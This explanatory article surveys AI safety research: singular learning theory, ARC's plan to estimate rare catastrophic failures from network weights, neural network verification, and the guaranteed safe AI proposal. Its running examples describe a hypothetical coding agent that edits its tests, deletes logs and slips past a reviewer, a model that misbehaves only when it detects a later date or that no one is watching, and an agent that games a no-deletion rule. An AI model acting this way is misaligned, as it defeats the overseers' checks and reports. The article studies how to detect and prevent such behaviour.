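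Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their sampling is "not under good theoretical control". They also changed the data far more than the theory allows, since it covers only small changes. They therefore use the calculation as a guide to the direction of the change and choose its strength by trial and error. They based those choices partly on the benchmarks, which probably inflates the results.

Even so, the estimates seem to contain useful information. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) found that estimated coefficients closely tracked how far researchers could compress models in the Pythia family, as you would expect if λ measures complexity. Ji and colleagues say that researchers have done this kind of work on Pythia models as large as 6.9 billion parameters. A noisy estimate may be good enough for comparing models or choosing data, even when its absolute value is hard to trust.

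### What a change in geometry leaves out

Even if the estimates of λ were perfect, researchers couldn't tell from a jump in λ alone whether the network had learned to copy repeated phrases, nest brackets or deceive its graders during training.

Ji and colleagues looked for a closer connection between geometry and function. By removing parts of Pythia-1B, they identified 26 of its 144 components that helped it match brackets. They measured the geometry around every component at 154 points in training. Changes in the steepness of the loss around a component correlated with changes in how much the model depended on it (median 0.51). But the correlation was almost the same, 0.50, when they compared each component's steepness with the typical importance of components across the model. Steepness therefore mostly followed a trend shared by the whole network. A count of constrained directions, which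 is closer to λ, was more specific to each component, but it barely reflected the growing importance of the components in the bracket circuit.

At the end of training, ranking the components by their estimated coefficients gave a similar order to ranking them by the effect of removing them, with a correlation of 0.64. On brackets in natural text, the correlation fell to 0.16. The experiment covered only one model and one simple task. The researchers had identified the circuit on artificial strings, so the lower correlation may be partly due to the test.

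One reply is that geometry could show when and where something changed and leave interpretability researchers to find out what. Susceptibilities help because they connect a change to particular training examples that a person can read, as with the refusals. Resolution's founders describe the limit slightly differently. They say the theory might provide the "knobs" for influencing a model, but the settings would have to come from other work on supervising AI.

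This division of labour would be useful only if important changes can be distinguished from ordinary learning, which also alters the geometry. UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, a list of research problems, lists as an open question whether the coefficients can predict when a model will gain a capability or change in honesty. Reinforcement learning makes the question harder because the formula assumes n examples from a fixed source, whereas an agent's behaviour determines what data it sees next. Wang and colleagues suggest applying patterning directly to reward hacking, but expect this to be harder than applying it to length bias because hacked answers are harder to separate from good ones.

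## Can rare failures be predicted from a network's weights?

If the coding agent tampered with its tests in 3 of every 10,000 tasks, a developer would have about a 5% chance of seeing no tampering in 10,000 trial runs. If users gave it a million tasks a day, it would tamper with tests in about 300 of them. Ruling out a rate a hundred times lower takes a hundred times as many trial runs.

A failure that is rare in tests can also become common in use. Hilton's *Low probability estimation* describes a model that behaves well unless it finds evidence that the year is 2032. Testers could put later dates on the news articles they show it, but a capable model might detect other details that don't fit those dates.

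The usual remedy for a rare failure is to search for inputs that trigger it and train the model on them. This works only if someone can find such an input. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) give an extreme case in which a model computes SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles any input into 256 bits. No feasible search will find an input that produces a chosen output, but because the outputs look random, the probability of any particular one is easy to estimate, at about 1 in 2^256.

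ARC, where Jacob Hilton is vice-president of research, hopes to estimate the probability of a model's failures in a similar way, from what the network computes.

### Three one-in-a-million conditions

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives a simple case in which a catastrophe happens only if three conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. For the coding agent, the conditions might be that it edits the tests, deletes the log and gets past the reviewer. If they are independent, the probability of all three is

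10^−6 × 10^−6 × 10^−6 = 10^−18

Seeing the catastrophe once would take about 10^18 runs. Someone who knew about the three conditions could instead estimate each one's probability separately, with about three million runs in all. The result would be rough, because each condition would occur only about once. With ten million runs per condition, the final estimate would typically be off by about 55%, which is easily good enough to tell 10^−18 from 10^−9.

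The calculation assumes that the three conditions are independent. If the agent did all three things whenever it concluded that nobody was watching, the true probability could be one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. The estimator therefore needs information, which ARC calls "advice", about how the conditions are connected inside the network.

Advice can correct an estimate that wrongly treats two conditions as independent. For example, suppose a circuit has three independent inputs, each of which is 1 half the time, and its output is 1 when "x₁ and x₂" and "x₂ and x₃" are both true. Treating the two conditions as independent gives a probability of 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16 that the output is 1. The advice would be that x₂ appears in both conditions, and accounting for this gives the correct probability, 1/8.

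ARC doesn't expect people to understand the advice for a large network. It could be as long as the list of weights and just as unreadable, provided a program can use it.

### What makes an estimate mechanistic?

ARC calls an estimate mechanistic if it follows from the network's structure, without the assumption that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a network takes 20 bits of input, so there are about a million possible inputs, and a researcher first estimates from its weights that the average output is 0. The researcher then tries 100 inputs, and the output is 1 every time. Ordinary sampling would put the average near 1. A mechanistic estimate would be about 0.0001, because only the 100 tested inputs would change it. To justify a higher estimate, the researcher would have to find a reason in the weights why other inputs should also give 1.

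A model that behaves well only when it detects a test could pass a hundred tests in a row, and those passes would be very little evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", although Hilton says its researchers can classify most cases with confidence.

### The matching sampling principle

If a researcher runs a network on N random inputs and averages the outputs, the expected squared error is the variance of the output divided by N. The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that mechanistic estimates need never do worse. For every network design there should be an estimator, and for every setting of the weights some advice not much longer than the weights themselves, that together achieve

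expected squared error ≤ variance of the output / N

in about the time that N runs would take. The advice could cheat by simply containing the answer, so ARC requires the same advice to work for questions drawn at random from a very large set.

ARC argues for the principle with a circuit that has 100 input bits. A simple analysis predicts that half of its outputs are 1s, but the true figure is 49%. Sampling would reveal the gap after about 10,000 runs, when the typical error is half a percentage point. ARC's intuition is that a gap this size must have a cause. Perhaps different parts of the circuit share inputs, as in the tiny example. Or perhaps only ten of the bits matter, and the circuit happens to output 1 on 502 of their 1,024 combinations. Nothing explains the 502, but the advice can identify the ten bits, and the estimator can then try every combination. This gives the exact answer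 with about a tenth as many runs as sampling.

Matching the accuracy of sampling wouldn't help with rare failures, though. Suppose a failure has a probability of one in a billion and the developer can run the network a million times. The formula allows an expected squared error of 10^−15. An estimator that always answered "zero" would have a squared error of only 10^−18, so it would meet the standard without giving the developer any useful information. ARC is therefore relying on more than the conjecture, because it expects an estimator that can match sampling on every network to do far better on trained ones, which have so much structure to exploit. The three-condition example makes this plausible, but ARC hasn't proved it.

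### The plan, from training to a safer model

A 2026 account by one of ARC's researchers describes the steps that ARC hopes to carry out.

1. A program watches the network train and records new structure as gradient descent builds it into the weights.
2. The program turns this record into advice for a mechanistic estimator.
3. The estimator combines the advice with a description of the inputs the model will meet, and estimates the probability of a catastrophe.
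4. Developers train the model to lower that estimate.

The program needs access to the training process because the finished weights might be unreadable. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody using a feasible amount of computing could learn more from its code than from running it. If a network's weights were scrambled this way, inspecting them after training would not help. ARC conjectures that finding the advice takes about as much computing as the training itself. That could double the total computing required, which ARC considers well worth it to avoid a catastrophe.

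The estimate also requires a catastrophe detector, which might be a group of trusted models that examines each output at length. Running the detector on everything the agent does would take too much compute, but the estimator could analyse the detector and the agent together as one large computation.

In the 2032 example, testers might generate news articles with random dates, presidents and events, and perhaps none would trigger the misbehaviour. The estimator could still identify three neurons that each respond to one detail and predict that the model would misbehave if all three were active at once. Developers could then train that behaviour away without having seen it.

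A model smarter than the detector could fool it. ARC proposes to address this with mechanistic anomaly detection, which would flag outputs that look good for an unusual reason. According to the 2026 account, nobody has turned this idea into a precise conjecture, and ARC has mostly set it aside for now. The first two steps of the plan are not much further along, as ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of finding structure and turning it into advice.

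### Rare outputs in small transformers

Wu and Hilton tested several ways to estimate rare events in transformers with one, two and four layers. Their stand-in for a catastrophe was the model choosing one particular token, which is a word or part of a word. The inputs were random strings from eight simple sources, such as Spanish words or Python code. For each source and model, they picked 256 tokens with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, which they measured by running the model on more than four billion inputs. They limited each estimation method to only 65,536 runs.

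The most successful methods used importance sampling, which oversamples inputs that cause the rare output and then weights the results to correct for the oversampling. Suppose a token appears exactly when an input starts with a certain rare word, which happens in one input in a million. A researcher can start half the sampled inputs with that word and count each success as two millionths. The average over all the samples is then one in a million, the correct probability.

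A rival method came closer to what ARC wants. It splits the network's internal state just before the output into two parts, then pairs the first part from each run with the second part from every run. The 65,536 runs yield about 4.3 billion combinations, but the method assumes that the two parts are independent. It beat plain sampling and lost to importance sampling at all three sizes. Hilton concluded that black-box methods were ahead. The term "black-box" is a little loose here, because the importance sampling methods also used gradients, while the white-box method used only the last layer.

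That ranking depends partly on the scoring. Importance sampling often found no trigger for the rarest tokens and returned an estimate of zero, which Wu and Hilton's scoring rule can't handle, so they adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) object that a developer wouldn't know those probabilities. They designed a score that accepts estimates of zero and tried a new method on the same models.

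Their method moves through the network's internal states towards the rare output in stages, so it can calculate one tiny probability as a product of larger ones. Six stages with a one-in-ten chance each give a combined chance of one in a million. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the method beat every earlier one on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with the recombination method on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, recombination did better because it tends to overestimate. A developer worried about catastrophes might well prefer that bias, unless it causes too many false alarms.

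All these experiments are far removed from a coding agent's work. Wu and Hilton point out that a developer who feared a single token could filter it out. Dangerous behaviour is more likely to involve a long series of actions. When an audience member raised this, Hilton agreed that the methods would eventually have to cover entire runs, including calls to outside programs, and that this sounded "scarily ambitious".

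### Networks with random weights

ARC's clearest success is with untrained networks. A common type of neuron passes on positive inputs and outputs zero for negative ones. If its input follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. This formula requires no sampling, whereas an average of 10,000 samples would typically be off by about 0.006.

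Later layers are harder, because neurons that share inputs have correlated outputs. ARC's method, cumulant propagation, carries statistics from layer to layer, starting with means, variances and correlations between pairs of neurons, then adding correlations among larger groups. Tracking more statistics gives a better estimate but takes more compute. With 1,000 neurons in each layer and enough compute for ten million runs, the method would track correlations roughly up to pairs, because there are about a million pairs but a billion triples.

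*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) analyses this method for multilayer perceptrons, plain networks in which each layer feeds the next. The theorem covers only the estimate's average accuracy over random weights, as the layers become infinitely wide. Parulekar and Liu note that the method can also beat sampling on low-probability events in such networks.

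This is real progress on the estimator, but only for networks with random weights. These contain no learned structure for advice to describe, so the rest of the plan isn't needed. ARC has also studied two-layer networks in which gradient descent trains only the second layer. By late 2025, ARC had a way to record the advice during training but no complete solution.

In 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and AIcrowd, a platform for machine learning competitions, launched the White-Box Estimation Challenge, which invited outsiders to improve on ARC's algorithms for random networks. According to one entrant's comment on *Returning to ARC*, the warm-up round began with an eight-layer network.

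### AlgZoo: stuck at 432 parameters

Trained networks are much harder to explain, even when they are very small. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks. ARC has spent the most time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list.

| Parameters | Length of list | Accuracy | ARC's estimate from the weights |
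|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | Almost 100% | Far cheaper than sampling |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | Roughly matches sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | None that matches sampling |

The 10-parameter network compares two numbers by computing a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where the coefficients depend on which of six regions the inputs fall in. In four regions, the coefficients can't produce a wrong answer. In the other two, they should be equal, but they differ by about 1 part in 2,048, so the network makes mistakes in a thin wedge where the two numbers are nearly the same. The wedge contains about 1 in 2π × 2,048 inputs, or 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured error rate.

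Checking every region like this becomes impossible for longer lists, because the number of regions grows exponentially. In the 432-parameter network, ARC's researchers explained 5 of the 16 neurons. Some track the largest number so far, and others track the largest number with one position left out. The researchers used this idea to build a 22-neuron network by hand, which reached 99% accuracy, better than the trained one. But they couldn't use their partial understanding to estimate the trained network's accuracy well. An estimate for one network could be right by luck, so ARC wants a method that also works when someone adds random noise to the weights.

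ARC would regard success on most of the larger AlgZoo models as a major breakthrough. The entrant in the estimation challenge has since claimed in a comment to have calculated the 432-parameter network's accuracy exactly from its weights. However, the code is private, and the comment includes no comparison of the compute used by this method and by sampling, which ARC's test requires.

### Two hypotheses behind the plan

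In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano rests the plan on the hypotheses that every regularity in a computation has an explanation and that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the regularity.

Mathematicians often reason as if every regularity had an explanation. Near one billion, about 1 number in 21 is prime. If primes were scattered independently, about 1 number in 430 would start a twin pair, two primes that differ by 2. The actual rate is about a third higher, partly because primes above 2 are all odd, so the number two places after such a prime is also odd and therefore more likely to be prime. Correcting for this and similar patterns brings the estimate into line with the count.

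David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from 2023 to January 2025, thought the Hadamard conjecture might be a counterexample. The conjecture is that for every size divisible by four, there is a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expected this to be true, but ARC's researchers could not find a simple argument for it.

The hypothesis about difficulty is the less certain of the two, and Christiano gives it less than even odds. People have usually managed to explain by hand the mathematical patterns they found by hand. Gradient descent finds much more complicated patterns, and the hope is that a similar search could find their explanations with a similar amount of computation. AlgZoo is discouraging because training a network with 432 parameters is trivial, yet several researchers have failed to explain it. But they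 worked mostly by hand, so their failure doesn't show how well an automatic search would do, and nobody has built one yet.

### Matolcsi's objections and ARC's answers

Matolcsi left the Alignment Research Center (ARC) feeling very sceptical of its plan, and gave the full version roughly no chance of working. ARC used its own blog to draw attention to the criticisms.

Matolcsi's main worry was that some of a network's behaviour has no explanation inside the network. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because of American history, which nobody can deduce from the weights. An explanation has to include some facts like this as assumptions. But if it could also include the assumption that the model behaves well when asked to, it would miss the deception that ARC wants to find.

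Another problem was the amount of computation required. A model might have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without connecting the two. A program rewarded for good explanations could use all its compute deriving a theory of gravity that the model never learned, and never reach anything relevant to deception.

Matolcsi also doubted that ARC could safely use explanations based on goals. We explain full supermarket shelves by saying that the staff are competent and that it's their job to fill them. "The agent is competent and wants the tests to pass" is the same kind of explanation, and it fits both an agent that writes a working compiler and one that edits the tests.

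By 2026 ARC had firmer answers to the first two objections. It now wants to explain everything the model computes and to take only facts about outside data as given. ARC's reason is that gradient descent has heavily optimised the model's weights to look good to people, and possibly to fool them. Nobody has optimised the world in that way, so it is fine to learn from samples how often users ask for homework help. ARC also prefers the simplest facts that suffice. It would rather assume "Obama follows Barack" than "this model always behaves well", which is about as complicated as the model itself.

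As for the resources required, ARC no longer tries to decide which behaviours deserve an explanation. The advice is supposed to cover all of the network's learned structure, and the estimator runs for longer to handle the remaining detail. On the question of goals, ARC concedes that its methods can't guarantee the safety of an AI system built by another AI system.

These answers make the plan clearer and easier to test, but also more ambitious. Most of the difficulty now lies in explaining a trained network completely, which ARC can't yet do for a network with 432 parameters. The distinction between computation and data is also largely untested, since ARC has spent very little time on concrete problems with real data.

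### Who decides what counts as a catastrophe?

Even a perfect estimator needs a definition of the event whose probability it estimates. A commenter on *Returning to ARC* argues that the definition can't come from the weights, because whether a model is aligned depends on what people wanted and on the circumstances. For example, if the coding agent changes a test, it may be cheating or correcting a mistake that the user asked it to fix, and its weights are the same in both cases.

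Researchers can define a failure precisely by using another model to identify it. Wu and Hilton suggest defining "writes buggy code" as GPT-4 answering yes when asked whether the code contains bugs. The estimate is then only as good as GPT-4's ability to detect bugs. Christiano suggests estimating the chance that something would look horribly wrong if people investigated. That would cover an agent that left traces of its tampering, but not one that could deceive the investigators. Christiano calls the approach "far from bulletproof". In its 2026 account, ARC describes the question of what to align a model to as the most neglected part of the agenda.

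The objection is right about the limits of the weights, but it matters less when the event is easy to define. The commenter accepts that mechanistic explanations could give strong assurance that a system won't read forbidden data or take an irreversible step without permission. Showing that an agent has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of wiping a disk without permission would be valuable even without a general definition of what users want.

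## What can be proved about an AI system, and what cannot?

A correct proof leaves no chance of error about whatever it covers, whereas an estimate like the ones ARC wants would leave some. For the coding agent, someone could try to prove things about the neural network that chooses its actions, the compiler it writes, or what happens when the agent works on a real computer for real people. So far, proofs about networks work only for fairly small networks and narrow requirements. Any proof about the real world depends on assumptions that the proof itself can't establish.

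### Bounds on a tiny network

A test checks one input. A verifier tries to cover a whole range of inputs with one calculation. Take a network with two inputs, two neurons and one output:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

y = h₁ − h₂

ReLU keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose x₁ is between 0.9 and 1.1, x₂ is between 0.4 and 0.6, and y must stay above 0.5.

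1. x₁ + x₂ is between 1.3 and 1.7, and x₁ − x₂ is between 0.3 and 0.7.
2. Both are always positive, so ReLU changes nothing, and h₁ and h₂ have the same ranges.
3. The lowest possible y is the lowest h₁ minus the highest h₂, which is 1.3 − 0.7 = 0.6. The highest is 1.7 − 0.3 = 1.4.

So y is between 0.6 and 1.4, and the requirement holds for all of the infinitely many inputs in the range. The bounds are sound, meaning that y can never fall outside them, but they are loose. For these inputs y is just 2x₂, because x₁ cancels out, so its true range is 0.8 to 1.2. The calculated lower bound is too low because it combines the lowest h₁, which needs x₁ to be 0.9, with the highest h₂, which needs x₁ to be 1.1. If the requirement had been that y stays above 0.7, it would have been true, but this method could not have proved it.

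The bounds get looser as the network gets deeper. Suppose the network has more layers, each of which takes the sum and difference of the two numbers from the layer before. After two layers, as above, the bounds on the difference are twice as wide as its true range. After four layers, the true range is 1.6 to 2.4, but the bounds are 0.4 to 3.6, which is four times as wide.

One remedy is to split the inputs into smaller ranges and bound each separately. Splitting the range of x₁ in half tightens the bounds on y to 0.7 and 1.3. But the number of cases grows quickly. A small colour image has 3,072 inputs, and halving the range of each would produce 2^3072 cases. Another remedy is to carry formulas through the network instead of ranges. A tool that records h₁ as x₁ + x₂ can cancel the x₁ and get the exact answer. But if a neuron's input could be either positive or negative, no single straight-line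 formula describes its output. The tool then has to use approximate formulas or treat the two cases separately, and each neuron treated this way can double the number of cases. The best verifiers combine these remedies.

### How large a network can verifiers handle?

Researchers have compared their verifiers in a yearly competition since 2020. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182.

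The largest network was an image classifier with 138 million weights, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties that the competition set for it. Each property was that certain small changes to a particular photograph, in some cases to a single pixel, would not change the label.

Transformers, the type of network behind chatbots, are harder to verify because they contain more kinds of nonlinear step. The competition's two vision transformers had only 68,000 to 76,000 weights. Its designers removed the easiest properties and those for which they could find a counterexample. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 properties in the benchmark, and a tool called ACT reported proofs of all 200. ACT's result may be a real advance, but without the known counterexamples, the benchmark is a poor test of whether a tool "proves" false statements.

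Verifiers make mistakes. The fourth-placed tool, NeuralSAT, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and even α,β-CROWN gave one. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so if a tool wrongly reports a proof and no other tool finds a counterexample, nobody notices the error. The organisers hope to eventually require proofs that another program can check. Rounding is another problem, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic but computers round their numbers.

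Developers can train networks to resist small changes to their inputs, but this makes them less accurate. One image classifier in the competition, trained to tolerate changes of up to 2/255 in each colour value, labelled 84% of images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove the label stable for 66%. For a network of the same design trained to tolerate changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 57% and 35%.

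The largest chatbots have far more weights than any of these networks, but defining what to prove may be a bigger problem than size. An engineer can define "nearly the same image" by limiting how much each pixel changes, but "nearly the same request" is much harder to define. One benchmark tried to do so for two small sentence classifiers, one of which dealt with users asking whether they were talking to a machine. A language model turned each sentence into a list of numbers, and the classifier received 30 numbers derived from that list. The designers generated rewordings of a sentence and drew the smallest box that contained all of their numbers. The tool then had to prove that the classifier gave the right answer everywhere in the box.

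α,β-CROWN proved this for 418 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662. It isn't obvious what either result means for actual language. A counterexample might not correspond to any sentence a person could type, and a rewording that the designers didn't think of might fall outside the box. The proofs also don't cover the language model that produced the numbers.

### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

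A verifier like α,β-CROWN doesn't require an explanation of how a network works. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross and colleagues asked whether having one would help. They tried to prove lower bounds on the accuracy of very small transformers trained to pick the largest number from a list.

Running the network on every possible list proves its exact accuracy. This is manageable for lists of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, since there are about 17 million, but with ten numbers there would be about 10^18. A researcher who has worked out how the network compares numbers can use this explanation to write a program that covers many lists at once. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a test for any explanation of how a network works. A good explanation should give a high lower bound on accuracy from a short calculation,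 while a wrong one should give a poor bound or need a long calculation.

Gross and colleagues found that a better understanding led to shorter proofs. Their main obstacle was what they call compounding structureless errors. An explanation never matches the weights exactly, and the leftover parts look like noise. Suppose there are 100 leftovers, each able to shift the output by up to 0.1 either way. If they were independent, they would mostly cancel, and the total would rarely be much more than 1. But a proof has to allow for all 100 shifting the output the same way, for a total of 10, which may make the bound useless.

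One way around this, which ARC takes, is to give up on the worst case and estimate what typically happens. The networks in these experiments had one layer and lacked some standard parts of a language model, so it is too early to tell whether this kind of proof could ever cover a coding agent.

### Proofs about what the agent produces

A proof about something the agent writes, such as a compiler, doesn't require anyone to understand or trust the network. The program that checks the proof can be just a few hundred lines long.

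*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an AI system that translates old C programs into Rust, a language that prevents many security faults. The old program largely serves as the specification, because the new one has to do the same thing. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark describes extracting the algorithm from a network that had learned to add numbers, writing it out as ordinary code, and proving that this code adds any numbers correctly. The proof applies to the code, so a developer who wants to rely on it has to run the code instead of the network. Nobody has found such a replacement for most of what a language model does.

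Even a proof about software depends on assumptions about the hardware. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. Those proofs held only for machines that behave as designed.

### The guaranteed safe AI design

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend proof to the effects of an AI system on the world. The seventeen authors, who include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, call their family of proposals guaranteed safe AI. It has three parts:

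- a **world model**, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings
- a **specification**, which states which effects are acceptable
- a **verifier**, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, or an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

The AI system itself can be an ordinary neural network that nobody understands. It proposes an action or a plan, which the verifier must approve before it takes effect. Dalrymple and colleagues think checking proposals may be easier than explaining the network, because the rules of a domain are often much simpler than the skill of acting well in it. The rules of chess, for instance, are far simpler than a program that plays chess well.

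Engineers could write the world model, or machine learning could produce it. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the possibilities, with a learned simulator that nobody can inspect near the bottom and models derived from the laws of physics near the top. They don't think a model needs the same level of detail everywhere, so a designer might model the sensors exactly and the people nearby only roughly.

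### What the guarantee depends on

One of their examples is a self-driving car, and a simplified version shows what such a proof would cover. The specification is that the car never hits a stationary obstacle. The world model assumes that the sensors detect every obstacle at least 60 metres ahead, that the car starts braking within half a second, and that the brakes reduce its speed by at least 6 metres per second every second. At a speed of v metres per second,

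stopping distance ≤ 0.5v + v² / (2 × 6)

At 24 metres per second, about 86 kilometres per hour, the stopping distance is 12 + 48 = 60 metres. So if the control software never lets the car exceed that speed, the car provably always stops in time.

On ice, the brakes might slow the car by only 2 metres per second every second. The car would then need 156 metres to stop and would hit the obstacle. The proof would still be correct, but one of its assumptions would be false.

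Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate this, and want the system to monitor its assumptions while it runs. The car could compare its actual braking with the world model's prediction whenever it slows down. If it braked less than predicted, a simpler backup controller could limit the speed to 14 metres per second, at which the car can stop within 60 metres even on this ice. That would work well on a road that is icy all the way along, but not if the first icy patch was just in front of the obstacle.

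The assumption about the sensors is harder to check. A neural network probably processes the camera images, and nobody can define "obstacle" in terms of pixels. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that engineers can still state the requirement for the car as a whole. This is true, but the proof then needs an assumption about how often the camera network misses obstacles, and the evidence for that assumption has to come largely from testing.

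Dalrymple and colleagues also show how to allow for an unreliable world model. If the chance that it is wrong is at most ε at each step, then a system that provably meets its specification in the model will meet it in reality, over n steps, with

probability ≥ (1 − ε)^n

Suppose ε is one in a million and the car takes ten steps a second. An hour's drive is 36,000 steps, and the guarantee holds with a probability of at least 96.5%. To reduce the possible failure rate to one in a million per hour, ε would have to be about 3 in 100 billion. Establishing that with 95% confidence from road tests alone would take about three million hours of driving in which the world model was never wrong. Engineers therefore still need to test the system, but they can use the proof to identify which assumptions to test.

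### Who can specify harm?

The car's specification was easy to write because a collision is a definite physical event. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that it would be much harder to specify that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, because whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the user and the world.

A developer could use a simpler rule that usually goes along with safety, such as that the coding agent never deletes a user's files. But an agent looking for ways round this rule could overwrite the files with blanks. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once someone optimises for it. A developer could also let a trained network decide what counts as harm, but then the proof, like ARC's estimates, would be only as good as that network's judgement.

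Specifying that a program does its job is often easier than specifying that it does no damage elsewhere. A commenter on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a critical post by Andrew Dickson, gives an example. Engineers could prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions. But to prove that it never triggers an unknown bug in somebody else's database server through a series of normal requests, they would need to describe every such bug on every machine the program might contact.

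Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most approaches to AI safety need a formal statement of what the system should aim for, and that AI could help by finding cases where two proposed specifications disagree. This is fair, but specification is a bigger problem for proofs than for ordinary testing, because a verifier checks only the specification it receives, while a person reading a transcript can notice a kind of harm that nobody thought to specify.

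### Is the world too complicated to model?

Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* makes the fullest case against the approach. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. They proved properties of the code, not that the rover would land safely. Dickson reports that about half of all Mars missions have failed, and that software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would have reduced the failure rate only from 50% to 40%.

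Dickson argues that it is far harder to prove things about biology, because proving a new DNA sequence harmless would require simulating years of its effects on a human body. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even with a perfect simulator, nobody could measure a body precisely enough to set up the simulation. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar complaint in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, comparing the demand for such a proof to asking for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

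Another commenter on the post calls this a straw man, because the actual proposal is for DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens. Dalrymple and colleagues do propose that, and it seems feasible, at least for the software that compares each order with a list. But they also imagine an AI system that verifies that the risk of harmful applications of any given sequence is below some limit. Dickson's objection applies to that version, and the narrower proposal doesn't protect against dangerous sequences that aren't on the list.

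The defenders also deny promising certainty. Martinez Suñe replies to Dickson that a specification may involve probabilities of harm, and that the approach doesn't depend on a failure rate of zero. That answers the charge of overconfidence, but it helps less with an incomplete world model, because the probabilities also come from the model. For example, a model that leaves out ice will underestimate the chance of a crash on ice.

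Dalrymple and colleagues reply more generally that every safety method depends on beliefs about the world, and building a world model at least means writing them down where others can challenge them. This is probably the best argument for the approach, and it would hold even if the proofs were weaker than hoped. They add that an AI system that can carry out a complicated and dangerous plan must be able to predict the world well, so a good enough world model must be possible. That doesn't quite follow, because a system trying to cause harm needs only one plan that works, while a verifier has to rule out harm from every plan it approves.

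### How far do the defences go?

A designer can sometimes avoid predicting the world by allowing for everything that might happen. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people this way, with a set of possible behaviours and a proof that covers all of them. This is the same worst-case reasoning as in infra-Bayesianism, and it can likewise make a system too cautious. Suppose a pedestrian 2 metres from the car's path might move at up to 3 metres per second in any direction. The pedestrian could be in front of the car within two-thirds of a second. With the reaction time and brakes assumed earlier, the car could be sure of stopping in time only if it passed at 1 metre per second, slower than walking pace. The car could drive normally under a less cautious model, but the proof would then hold only if pedestrians don't suddenly step out.

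A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the approach, calls it "risible" to claim that anyone can build cautious models that are still useful, or specify and verify nontrivial safety properties. The commenter likes monitoring but thinks a real guarantee would make it pointless. That seems wrong, because the guarantee holds only under certain conditions, and the monitor checks whether they are met. The first complaint is too sweeping, since the car's stopping distance is a nontrivial property, but it does apply to most situations that involve people.

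In the comments on Dickson's post, Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the proposal, defends the narrower aim of protecting software, cryptography and hardware from attack by AI. Omohundro points out that engineers don't need to verify arbitrary systems if they design new ones to be verifiable. Protecting computer systems looks like the most promising use of the approach, because designers can specify who may read a file or use a key, and can model a computer far better than a human body. But, as another commenter objects, a hostile AI could build what it needs outside the protected systems.

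Dickson also points out that, in practice, a user needs to know that a proof applies to the machine they are using. Someone who talks to a chatbot over the internet can check the proof but can't see what is running at the other end. Dalrymple and colleagues propose hardware that would reveal tampering, but Dickson expects outsiders would also need continuous inspections, which AI companies might refuse.

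For the coding agent, a developer could realistically try to prove that the agent's actions can't change the test files or reach the network, assuming the hardware works. Such a proof would not cover what the agent tells the user. One commenter on the same defence asks how anyone could model human psychology cautiously enough to prove that an AI system won't exploit it. If the model of psychology allowed for every way a person might react, the verifier could approve almost no messages. If it ruled some reactions out, a persuasive system might still provoke one of them.

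## What have formal methods delivered for AI safety so far?

The largest public attempt to build the guaranteed safe AI design is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple launched it in 2024 to put powerful AI systems behind mathematically verified checks. ARIA has since dropped that goal, at least for now, and is paying researchers to protect software from attack instead. Formal methods have made the most progress in verified software, much of it in the autumn of 2026 and with AI writing the proofs.

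### ARIA's change of plan

ARIA originally wanted to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents. For example, if a powerful model proposed a way to run an electricity grid, the gatekeeper would approve the proposal only if there was a proof that it was safe enough in a mathematical model of the grid. ARIA hoped that successful demonstrations would build agreement that nobody should deploy powerful AI without a gatekeeper.

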